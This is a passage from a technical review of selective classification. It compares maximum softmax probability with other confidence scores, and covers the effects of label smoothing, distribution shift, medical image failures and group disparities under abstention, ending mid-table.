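Across these datasets, no method that needs a special loss consistently beat MSP, and such a method should have a clear advantage somewhere. These results still don't show that training for abstention never works. Twenty tuning trials may be too few for methods with several extra settings, and Pugnana and colleagues tuned methods such as SelectiveNet at only three of the seven coverages. They also note that neural networks are not the best models for tabular data.

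### Which ordinary networks rank their errors well?

If MSP is about as good as the alternatives, the quality of abstention depends mainly on the network that supplies the probabilities. Galil and colleagues measured that quality for 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The best were vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. One ViT was right on 99% of its answers at 47% coverage and on 95% at 80% coverage.

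High overall accuracy did not guarantee high accuracy on the inputs a network chose to answer. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, because some of its most confident answers were wrong. A ViT with lower overall accuracy stayed above 95% at every coverage below one half. Larger and more accurate networks were better at ranking their errors below their correct answers in some families, but worse in others.

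Galil and colleagues could not identify which part of the successful training methods made the difference for ViTs. The type of network doesn't explain their success, since other training methods produced ViTs with ordinary results, and neither does the amount of data. A very large ViT, pretrained on four billion images with the aim of producing good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC for errors of 0.877, while the best ViT in the study reached 0.885 with fewer parameters and less pretraining data.

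They did find that distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", improved ranking more than the other techniques they examined. This evidence is stronger than the comparison between families because they compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether training included distillation. Students often ranked their errors better than their teachers did, and it is still unclear why.

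Temperature scaling also improved the AUROC of most networks, whereas Rabanser and Papernot found that it barely changed the ranking on CIFAR-100. Different temperatures may explain the discrepancy. In Galil and colleagues' study, the networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which makes their probabilities more extreme, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Networks trained with plain cross-entropy are usually overconfident and need a temperature above 1. At very low temperatures, MSP ranks inputs almost exactly by the margin between the top two logits, so the improvements suggest that the margin was the better score for some networks.

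More recent networks show the same disconnect between accuracy and ranking. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report these figures for MSP on ordinary ImageNet images:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.876 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.7% | 0.848 |
| ViT-B/16, first version | 84.5% | 0.878 |
| ViT-B/16, second version | 85.1% | 0.865 |
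| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.861 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 0.871 |

The least accurate network has the second-highest AUROC. The two versions of ViT-B/16 have the same architecture and pretraining data but differ in fine-tuning. The second is more accurate, but its confidence scores are worse at separating errors from correct predictions.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, a common training technique, accounts for some of these differences. It replaces the target of 1 for the true class with 1 − α + α/K, where K is the number of classes, and gives every other class α/K. This discourages extreme predictions and often raises accuracy. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks from scratch and changed only α. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly reduced the error rate at high coverage but increased it as coverage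 fell, and the harm grew with α. To reach an error rate of 1%, every network trained with smoothing had to reject almost all inputs.

Xia and colleagues found the same effect in networks that label each pixel of a street scene. Networks trained with and without label smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the one trained with smoothing was very confident. They also checked the classifiers that had ranked their errors surprisingly badly in earlier surveys, including that of Galil and colleagues. Many had been trained with label smoothing.

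Smoothing would not cause this problem in an ideal network. The best output for class k would be (1 − α)η_k + α/K, which ranks inputs in the same order as η_k, so Chow's rule would need only a new threshold, (1 − α)(1 − c) + α/K. The harm must therefore come from the imperfect fit of real networks, and Xia and colleagues explain it through the gradients used in training.

Take an input on which the network's chosen class is wrong with probability e. Compared with plain cross-entropy, smoothing adds an average downward push on that class's logit of

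α(1 − 1/K − e).

For α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, smoothing pushes the largest logit down by about 0.10 if the prediction is certainly right and 0.04 if it is wrong 60% of the time. The push is therefore strongest where high confidence would be justified, so correct predictions lose more confidence than errors and the two become harder to tell apart.

This also explains why normalised logits can help. Xia and colleagues credit Cattelan and Silva with the method, which divides the logits by their overall size before taking the largest. Training with smoothing suppresses the largest logit less on likely errors, so a high logit partly reflects weaker suppression. The division offsets this imbalance because it reduces confidence more when the largest logit is high. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it recovered most of the coverage lost to smoothing. Networks trained with plain cross-entropy have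 no such imbalance, so the same gain should not be expected for them.

Cattelan and Silva found that normalisation repaired many classifiers with unusually poor rankings, and that selective performance then depended almost entirely on accuracy. Much of the variation between public classifiers may therefore come from a fault in how MSP computes confidence from their outputs, which users can fix without retraining.

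### Information that MSP leaves out

A better confidence score computed from the logits still can't use information that the final layer has discarded. Rabanser and Papernot looked for such information but did not establish whether it improves the ranking or only the calibration. Shin and Kim avoided this problem by using the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) has been described as having a "structural blind spot". ViT-B/16 represents each image by 768 features, and MSP reduces them to one number. Near any image, the features can change in 767 independent directions without changing MSP, to a first approximation. The same is true of every score that is a single smooth function of the features, including one that improves on MSP. MSP must therefore ignore some information in the features, but only experiments can show whether that information would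 help to find errors.

Their own score, CANARY, measures how unusual an image is in directions that the classifier makes little use of. It takes four steps:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them.
2. In the remaining directions, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
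3. Convert this distance and MSP into percentiles s_r and s_m, by comparing them with the values for correctly classified validation images.
4. Combine them as w·log s_m + (1 − w)·log s_r, with the weight w tuned on validation images.

The distance alone performs worse than MSP, with an AUROC of 0.747 compared with 0.878 for ViT-B/16 on ordinary ImageNet images. Comparing an image only with its predicted class, rather than with all training images, raised the AUROC of such distances by 5.6 points when they were used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they were combined with MSP. Shin and Kim conclude that MSP already captures most of what these distances measure, which is how clearly an image belongs to its class.

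The tuned weights also suggest that most of the useful information on familiar data comes from MSP. MSP received a weight of 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, 0.80 for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose MSP was worst at ranking errors. CANARY also cannot detect a confident error when the image looks typical of the wrong class in every direction CANARY measures.

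## Do confidence scores still find the errors when the data shift?

The comparisons in the previous section used test data that resemble the training data. After deployment, a hospital may replace its scanner, dirt may build up on a camera lens, or customers may start asking about a new product. Such a distribution shift can harm a selective classifier in three ways:

- Accuracy falls, so there are more errors to catch.
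- The ordering worsens, so low confidence no longer marks the errors as well as before.
- The old threshold no longer gives the promised error rate.

Lower accuracy requires a better classifier, and poorer ranking of correct predictions above errors requires a better confidence score. A modest set of labelled examples from the new setting may be enough to correct the threshold. But many studies report a single number that combines accuracy with ranking, and they never test a threshold carried over from the old data.

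### Separating the three failures

Accuracy can fall without making the answers unreliable. Suppose a classifier has the true posterior for every input, and the inputs become harder. Under Chow's rule, it then abstains more often, but each answer still has an error probability of at most c, so the shift mainly reduces coverage.

The threshold can fail even when the classifier is as good as before. For example, a hospital might choose its threshold on a mixture of clear and blurry scans, then receive many more blurry ones from a new clinic.

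| Accepted scans | Error rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Blurry | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| All accepted scans | | 1.9% wrong | 5.5% wrong |

The first overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, and the second is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. The model is unchanged, so any given scan would get the same label and confidence as before. A certificate of at most 2% errors would have held for the old mixture but not for the new one. The rise of 3.6 points equals the increase in the share of blurry scans (40 points) times the difference in error rates (9 points), so the error rate at a fixed threshold changes most when the accepted inputs differ widely in difficulty.

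To get back to 2% at the present error rate on blurry scans, the hospital would have to reject seven of every eight blurry scans it now accepts, so that they make up only one in nine accepted scans. A higher threshold can do this only if the blurry scans have lower scores than the clear ones.

If wrong answers no longer tend to get lower confidence scores than correct ones, no threshold helps much. A classifier may label an unfamiliar malignant lesion benign as confidently as it would a lesion that really is benign. Raising the threshold then removes right and wrong answers alike.

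Abstaining can still be worthwhile after any of these failures, because it lowers the error rate as long as errors are more common among the rejected inputs than among the answered ones. An error rate of 5.5% is higher than the hospital promised, but it may be far below the rate for answering every scan.

### Corrupted images

Artificial shifts are the easiest to study. CIFAR-10-C, a standard test set, applies 19 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The labels stay the same, so this is covariate shift.

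Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of methods on corrupted images and on shifted text and advertising data. As the shift grew, accuracy fell and the predicted probabilities became less reliable for every method. Ensembles did best. Temperature scaling, fitted on unshifted data, calibrated the probabilities well on similar data but much less well under strong shifts. Under shift, a confidence of 80% no longer meant an accuracy of 80%, so a confidence threshold could no longer be relied on to give the expected accuracy. But calibration error doesn't measure whether wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones, so it can't show whether abstaining still removed errors.

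Rabanser and Papernot studied the whole trade-off between accuracy and coverage. They moved, rotated and sheared a simple two-dimensional dataset, and tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10-C at three severities. In both cases, stronger shifts pushed selective accuracy further below the benchmark that ranks every error last. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs.

The gap grows when accuracy falls, even if the ordering stays equally good, so a wider gap alone doesn't show that the ordering has worsened. For example, if a score ranks half of all errors below every other prediction and scatters the other half at random among the remaining predictions, its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.75 whatever the error rate.

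| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when answering everything | 5% | 30% |
| AUROC for errors | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| Gap to the benchmark at 50% coverage | 2.6 points | 17.6 points |

The gap grows almost sevenfold, although the score separates errors from correct answers just as well as before. Abstaining on half of the inputs also cuts the error rate by a similar fraction in both cases.

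Kalita and Singh (2026) measured AUROC directly in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* and found that the ordering does get worse. For 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC of MSP was 0.920 on clean images and 0.835 over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. For a second set of networks, tested on corruptions that the researchers made themselves, it fell from 0.883 to 0.815. Both corrupted values are far above 0.5, so rejecting the least confident images still helps on average.

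The shift harmed the threshold more. On the four kinds of noise in CIFAR-10-C, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. A user who applies Chow's rule to such probabilities will classify many images on which abstaining would give a lower expected loss. Average confidence was also a poor way to estimate accuracy without labels, missing the true value by 9.1 percentage points on average on the researchers' own corruptions.

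### When does a second signal help?

Kalita and Singh mainly wanted to know whether another signal could make up for misleading confidence. They tested perturbation consistency, which measures whether a prediction stays the same under small changes to the input. They ran the network on six altered versions of each image: one rotated by two degrees, one slightly brightened, one with higher contrast, one with faint noise, one blurred and one compressed as a JPEG.

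The consistency score is the mean of two quantities, the share of the six versions that keep the original label and one minus the average change in the largest class probability. If four versions keep the label and the probability changes by 0.12 on average, the score is (0.667 + 0.88)/2, or about 0.77.

On clean images, this score was worse than MSP at finding errors. Its AUROC was 0.904 for the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.920 for MSP, and it was lower than MSP's for every other family of models in the study. The seven runs per image made prediction 8 to 15 times slower.

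A simple inequality helps to explain this. For a changed image to get a different label, some other class's logit must overtake the winner's, so the changes in those two logits must together make up at least the margin between the top two logits. If Δ is the vector of changes in all the logits, a label can flip only if

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the vector. For example, suppose the margin is 2 and blurring lowers the winning logit by 0.8 and raises the rival's by 0.7. Their difference shrinks by 1.5, so the label stays the same.

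Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The margin is already known from the original image. The movement adds information about errors only if, among images with the same original logits, the logits tend to move differently for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Kalita and Singh proved that otherwise no combination of consistency and logits can beat the best score computed from the logits alone. When they compared images with similar margins, the size of the movement identified errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than chance.

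A score can still beat MSP under the theorem, because MSP is only one function of the logits. Averaging the predicted probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. Averaging uses the extra runs to improve the probability estimates, whereas the consistency score only measures how much the predictions disagree.

Noise was an exception to the general pattern, as consistency beat the margin on all four noise corruptions, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. The most useful change was blurring, which on its own gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so it is more likely to change a prediction that the noise caused than a correct one. Two noisy images with the same logits can therefore respond differently to blurring, which the theorem requires for a gain.

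Over all 19 corruptions, however, consistency had an AUROC of 0.828, slightly below MSP's 0.835, so it is not a general defence. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine consistency with confidence, but its benefit depended on the training data.

| Labelled data used to train the combination | Tested on | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same noise corruption | Noise | +0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | Noise | +0.067 |
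| Clean images only | Noise | +0.009 |
| Other families of corruption | Noise | +0.002 |
| Other families of corruption | Digital effects | −0.012 |
| Other families of corruption | Blur | −0.046 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that the user has already observed and labelled. That is true of the trained combination, but the plain blurring score needs no labels, so a user who knows that a camera produces noisy images could try it. However, Kalita and Singh singled out blurring after seeing the results, so it probably looks somewhat better than it would on new data.

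Deliberate attacks were the other exception. An attacker can often make a network confidently wrong by changing each colour value in an image by at most 2/255, too little for a person to notice. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.32. Wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones, so abstaining on the least confident images would usually be worse than answering everything. The consistency score reached 0.87 on the same mixture.

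An attacker who knows about the consistency check can also try to keep the wrong label stable. At a limit of 4/255, this lowered the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones from 0.81 to 0.09. But the attack changed the network's label on only 6% of images, compared with 98% for an attacker who ignored the check. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind, so a stronger one may be able to change most labels and still evade the check.

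### New hospitals and other natural shifts

Unlike an artificial corruption, a move to a new hospital can change the patients, the equipment and the types of disease at the same time. Rabanser and Papernot tested a tumour classifier on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. Selective accuracy again fell further below the benchmark. As with CIFAR-10-C, the published curves combine the effects of lower accuracy and worse ordering by confidence, and the experiment did not apply a threshold set at the old hospitals to the new one.

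*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) compared confidence scores over a wider range of shifts, including corruptions, new subtypes of familiar classes, images from new places and new classes. MSP was the best method overall, although many of its rivals had been proposed specifically for unfamiliar data. The comparison used the AURC, which measures the classifier and its score together. The results therefore show which systems made fewer confident errors, but not whether this was due to their accuracy or to how well their scores ranked the predictions.

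Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, extended this approach to medicine. A "silent failure" is a wrong prediction that gets a high confidence score, so nobody is alerted to it. They compared nine confidence scores on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. To imitate real shifts, they reserved whole clinics or data collections, batches of microscope images, or subtypes of lesions and nodules for testing.

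The table shows the AURC in per cent, averaged over three training runs, for five of the nine scores. Lower is better. The last column shows results for a method by DeVries and Taylor for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

| Test data | MSP | MSP with Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, no shift | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
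| Chest X-rays, new collections | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| Skin lesions, no shift | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Skin lesions, new clinics | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions, new subtypes | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Cells, no shift | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Cells, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodules, no shift | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
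| Lung nodules, new subtypes | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 20.2 |

Every score got worse on every shifted test set, but how much worse depended heavily on the shift. For skin lesions, a new clinic raised the AURC of MSP from 0.54% to 0.80%, while new subtypes raised it to 49.3%. An AURC that high means that either the classifier was wrong on at least 49.3% of the new lesions, or, at some coverage, its most confident answers were wrong more often than its answers as a whole. In either case, the system was close to useless for choosing between benign and malignant.

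Good performance on familiar data did not reliably predict good performance after a shift. On cells and lung nodules without a shift, Deep Gamblers and the method of DeVries and Taylor both had a lower (better) AURC than MSP. On new batches of cells and new subtypes of nodules, both did worse than MSP, even though DeVries and Taylor designed their method for unfamiliar data. A score that a network learns from its training examples may depend on signs of error that don't apply to shifted data.

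Bungert and colleagues write that no method beat MSP across the whole range of tests, but their full results slightly favour dropout. Averaging predictions over dropout gave a lower AURC than plain MSP in eight of 13 tests and the same in four, though the improvement was never much more than one point. In the Deep Gamblers networks, replacing the abstention output with a softmax probability averaged over dropout lowered the AURC in 11 of 13 tests. This fits Feng and colleagues' earlier finding that such selectors do worse than the softmax scores of the same networks, though dropout may account for part of the gain.

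Similar shifts sometimes gave opposite results, which are not visible in the averages. The method of DeVries and Taylor was the best of the nine on skin images from one cancer centre in New York but fell behind other methods on those from a hospital in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout helped when the images were too bright but hurt when they were too dark. A method's performance at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform at another. In a more recent benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts*, Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026) similarly found that no single score was best in every setting.

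To see why silent failures, or errors made with high confidence, occur, Bungert and colleagues mapped the images by the network's internal features. Some malignant lesions from the New York centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and they lay deep inside the group of benign images. The network confidently misclassified them because they looked like typical benign lesions. Most silent failures lay near the boundary between the classes, where the confidence score should have been low. A better score could still catch these, but the failures deep inside the benign group may need better training data.

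The benchmark doesn't report accuracy separately in its main results or test a fixed threshold, so it can't show how much each of the three failures contributed. Bungert and colleagues report that rejecting low-confidence cases reduced silent failures, but they judged the remaining rate too high for clinical use on three of the four tasks. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* reports that selective classification in screening for diabetic eye disease failed under covariate shift, even with Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights.

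### Classes that were missing from the training data

Under new-class shift, any answer the classifier gives is wrong because the true class is not one of its options, so the only right decision is to abstain. For example, a classifier trained on ten kinds of object must divide all of its probability among those ten, even when the image shows something else.

Many researchers treat this problem as out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. Jaeger and colleagues object that this is the wrong target for a system meant to prevent errors. A detector gets credit for rejecting a slightly blurred photograph that the classifier labels correctly and for accepting a familiar-looking one that the classifier labels wrongly, whereas a selective classifier should accept the first and reject the second.

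The two aims agree for new classes, and MSP does fairly well. Kalita and Singh tested how well several scores separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from images of other classes. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes.

| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | A hundred other objects (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 0.801 |
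| Perturbation consistency | 0.841 | 0.844 |

These AUROCs measure how well each score separates the two sources. CIFAR-100 objects resemble CIFAR-10 objects more than house numbers do, and every score except the consistency score was worse at detecting the CIFAR-100 images. Measuring distance from the training data worked no better than MSP on either set.

Even when confidence scores separate errors from correct answers well, a threshold set on familiar data may not keep its error rate after a shift. Suppose a classifier errs on 7% of familiar images if it answers them all, and a threshold lets it answer 80% of them with an error rate of 1%. The same threshold also lets it answer 20% of images from new classes. If 100 of the next 1,000 images belong to new classes, the classifier answers 720 familiar images with about 7 errors, and 20 new ones, all wrong. Its selective risk, the error rate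 on the images it answers, is then about 3.7% instead of 1%, and new classes cause nearly three-quarters of the errors. Abstaining is still much better than answering everything, which would give 163 errors, but the user gets no warning that the error rate has risen above 1%.

### Questions from unfamiliar sources

In text tasks, poorly calibrated confidence scores can also fail to rank correct answers above errors. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and questions from five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When it used its softmax probabilities to decide which questions to answer, it could answer only 48% of them while keeping 80% accuracy.

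An invented example shows why a mixture is difficult. It has four equally large groups of questions:

| Source | Confidence | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 95% |
| Familiar | 0.7 | 80% |
| New | 0.9 | 70% |
| New | 0.7 | 45% |

Within each source, higher confidence means higher accuracy, but high-confidence answers to new questions are less reliable than lower-confidence answers to familiar ones. The model's accuracy is 82.5% if it answers the half of the questions with the highest confidence, and 87.5% if it answers the two most reliable groups, both familiar. Rescaling all the scores in the same way can't close this gap, because the two groups with a confidence of 0.9 would still have equal scores. To close it, the system needs some way to tell the sources apart.

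Abstention still helped in both the example and the experiment. Answering everything in the example gives an accuracy of 72.5%. In the experiment, the model had to decline more than half of the questions to reach 80% accuracy, so its accuracy on all of them must have been below 80%. Kamath and colleagues also trained a second model to predict errors, partly using questions from outside SQuAD, which raised coverage to 56% at 80% accuracy.

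A confidence score that does well when tested on one source at a time could still do badly on the mixture of questions that users send. The AUROC for each source measures only how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones within that source. When the questions are pooled, the AUROC also depends on whether a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in every source.

### When the class proportions change

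In label shift, the images within each class look the same, but some classes become more or less common. Kalita and Singh found such a shift in OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans with four classes. Scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, make up 8% of the training set and scans of normal eyes 47%, while each class makes up 25% of the test set. One network recognised only 12% of the test scans with drusen. Its wrong answers on these scans were as stable under small changes as its other answers, so a consistency check would not have exposed them.

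To test whether the class proportions were the cause, the researchers created the same problem in CIFAR-10. They removed 98% of the training images of birds and cats and left the test set balanced. The network's recognition rate for these two classes fell from 77% to 9%, but its predictions on them still kept the same label under 82% of the small changes, compared with 87% before.

If the new proportions are known, the correction is to multiply each class probability by the new share of that class divided by the old share, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a scan that the network rates as 90% normal and 10% drusen, the multipliers are 0.25/0.472 for normal and 0.25/0.080 for drusen, and the corrected probabilities are about 60% and 40%. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule answers "normal" before the correction and abstains after it.

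Across all the networks that Kalita and Singh trained on the retinal scans, this correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. But predictions were still more stable than accurate, and the correction removed only about 40% of the difference. It removed about 15% when the new proportions were estimated from unlabelled scans, as a hospital would usually have to do.

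## Does abstention reduce errors for every group?

Selective risk is an average over all answered inputs, so it can fall while some people get less reliable answers than they would without abstention. This can happen even without a shift in the data. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which some feature often accompanies the label but does not define it. For example, X-rays that show fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) often also show a chest drain, because doctors use drains to treat the condition. Each combination of label and feature forms a group.

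| Dataset | Task | Accompanying feature | Smallest group | Its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 |
| CheXpert-device | pleural effusion or not | support device | effusion without a device | 5,467 of 112,100 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of Christianity | toxic comments that mention it | 2,446 of 269,038 |
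| MultiNLI | does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | negation words | "follows" with a negation | 1,521 of 206,175 |

The smallest group usually also had the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, the lowest accuracy was on "leaves open" pairs with a negation.

Jones and colleagues trained ordinary networks and ranked predictions by MSP. As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group did not always rise. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell, so the more confident predictions in that group were more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, it rose at some coverages and fell at others. On MultiNLI, it rose slowly. When average coverage there went from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group, cutting its error rate by 29%, and from 77% to 95% on the second worst, cutting its error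 rate by 78%. Confidence scores from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

### Two groups under one threshold

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with signed margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, they measure confidence as ½·log(s/(1 − s)), where s is the MSP, so confidence is 0 when s = 1/2. At a threshold τ, the classifier is right on inputs with margins of at least τ, wrong on those with margins of at most −τ, and abstains on the rest.

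Suppose group A has 900 images and group B has 100. Margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the mean is 1.5 in A and −0.25 in B. The threshold is τ = 1, which corresponds to an MSP of 0.88.

| Group | Right / wrong, answering everything | Accuracy | Right / wrong, with the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 840 / 60 | 93% | 622 / 6 | 99% |
| B | 40 / 60 | 40% | 11 / 23 | 32% |
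| Both | 880 / 120 | 88% | 633 / 29 | 96% |

Abstaining can't add errors, and the number of wrong answers in group B fell from 60 to 23. But B lost 74% of its right answers and only 62% of its wrong ones, so the answers it still gets are less reliable, even though the last row alone shows a clear improvement.

Let F(m) be the share of a group's margins that are at most m, and f its density. Accuracy rises with the threshold when

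f(−τ)/F(−τ) ≥ f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)).

The left side is the rate at which raising τ removes the remaining wrong answers, and the right side is the same rate for right answers. In group B at τ = 1, the rates are 1.33 and 1.73, so raising the threshold by 0.01 removes about 1.3% of the remaining wrong answers and 1.7% of the right ones. The rate is higher for right answers because they are farther from the centre of the normal distribution, and its tail thins out proportionally faster with distance.

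Jones and colleagues proved that, as the threshold rises, accuracy never falls if it starts at 50% or more and never rises if it starts below 50%. The proof assumes that the margins are symmetric around their mean and that the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. The result fits CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group started below 50%. It does not explain Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where accuracy on the worst group started above 50%, rose and then fell. The margins in those groups were not symmetric, with a longer tail of confident errors.

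A group can also fall behind while its accuracy improves. If the mean margin in B were +0.25, the threshold would raise B's accuracy from 60% to 68%. Jones and colleagues compare such gains with a "group-agnostic reference", which gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. Here the reference would keep 72% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones in each group, giving B an accuracy of 87%. On all five datasets, the real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. The researchers also proved that this must happen when the two groups' margin distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only in position, as they do in this example.

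### Why the confident errors gather in one group

A network that relies on an accompanying feature gets two cues that usually agree but conflict in groups where the feature misleads. Suppose half of all X-rays show effusion, and the presence or absence of a device matches the label 90% of the time in both classes. A missing device then divides the odds of effusion by 9. The table shows the effect on patients who have effusion but no device if the network combines this cue with the appearance of the lungs as independent evidence.

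| Odds of effusion from the lungs alone | Odds after counting the missing device | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 20 to 9 | "effusion" (right) | 69% |
| 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 | "no effusion" (wrong) | 75% |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 | "no effusion" (wrong) | 90% |

The network is least confident in the clearest case because the lungs and the missing device suggest opposite diagnoses. When the lungs show little disease, the missing device determines the prediction, and the network is confidently wrong. With a threshold of 80%, it would abstain on the patient it diagnosed correctly and still miss the one whose lungs show little disease. Jones and colleagues point out that this group matters most clinically, since it includes patients whom nobody has yet diagnosed or treated.

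However, accuracy in such a group can be low even when the confidence scores are correct. If the two cues are independent within each class, the confidences in the table are the true posteriors, and Chow's rule would make the same decisions. The group contains only patients with effusion, but the classifier doesn't have this information when it answers or abstains. The scores become wrong if the link between device and disease is weaker after deployment than in training.

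### Do larger pretrained models avoid the problem?

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two versions of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, without retraining them for the task. These models classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The researchers ranked predictions by the margin between the top two logits, which for two classes gives the same order as MSP. On Waterbirds, at a target coverage of 80%, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. For OpenAI's CLIP, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the group-agnostic reference. Placing the same bird on a different type of background changed the margin, which supports the explanation that the cues conflict.

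Ranking by the largest logit alone shrank the coverage gaps to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a set of 60 kinds of object photographed in six contexts, this ranking raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Larger versions of CLIP showed the same pattern on both datasets.

Sahoo and colleagues also proved that a score gives equal coverage to all groups at every threshold only if it is statistically independent of group membership. Random numbers meet this condition, so a method can narrow the coverage gap between groups by making the score less informative. They therefore compared the largest logit with margins mixed with random noise. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, some mixture was at least as good as the largest logit on both the coverage gap and the error rate, and better on one of them.

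Unequal coverage can still be harmful in itself. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so sending uncertain cases to human decision-makers can widen existing disparities. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could use uncertainty estimates as a pretext for not serving people it would rather avoid.

### Changing the training

Large differences in accuracy between groups at full coverage tend to grow when a classifier abstains, so Jones and colleagues first tried to remove them with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). This method minimises the average training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at nearly the rate of the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO needs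 a group label for every training example but none at test time.

*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Bu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) targets the confidence score instead. It proves that if a two-class score is calibrated within every group, raising the threshold improves accuracy in every group, because each group's least confident answers are also its least reliable. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for predicting numbers.

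In Bu and colleagues' theorem, members of a group share an attribute, such as sex, but not necessarily a label. The theorem can't cover the groups that Jones and colleagues use, because in a group where everyone has effusion, the probability of effusion is 1 whatever the score.

To approach calibration within groups, Bu and colleagues look for features that predict the label in the same way for every group, a condition called sufficiency. They fit a separate predictor for each group on features that all groups share. The training loss adds a penalty when a group's own predictor gives the true label a higher probability than a randomly chosen group's predictor does. This method also needs group labels during training.

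The table compares ordinary training with both remedies. Accuracy is averaged over all coverages. The precision gap is the difference between two groups in the share of positive answers that are correct, also averaged over coverages.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Group DRO | Sufficiency | Precision gap: ordinary | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
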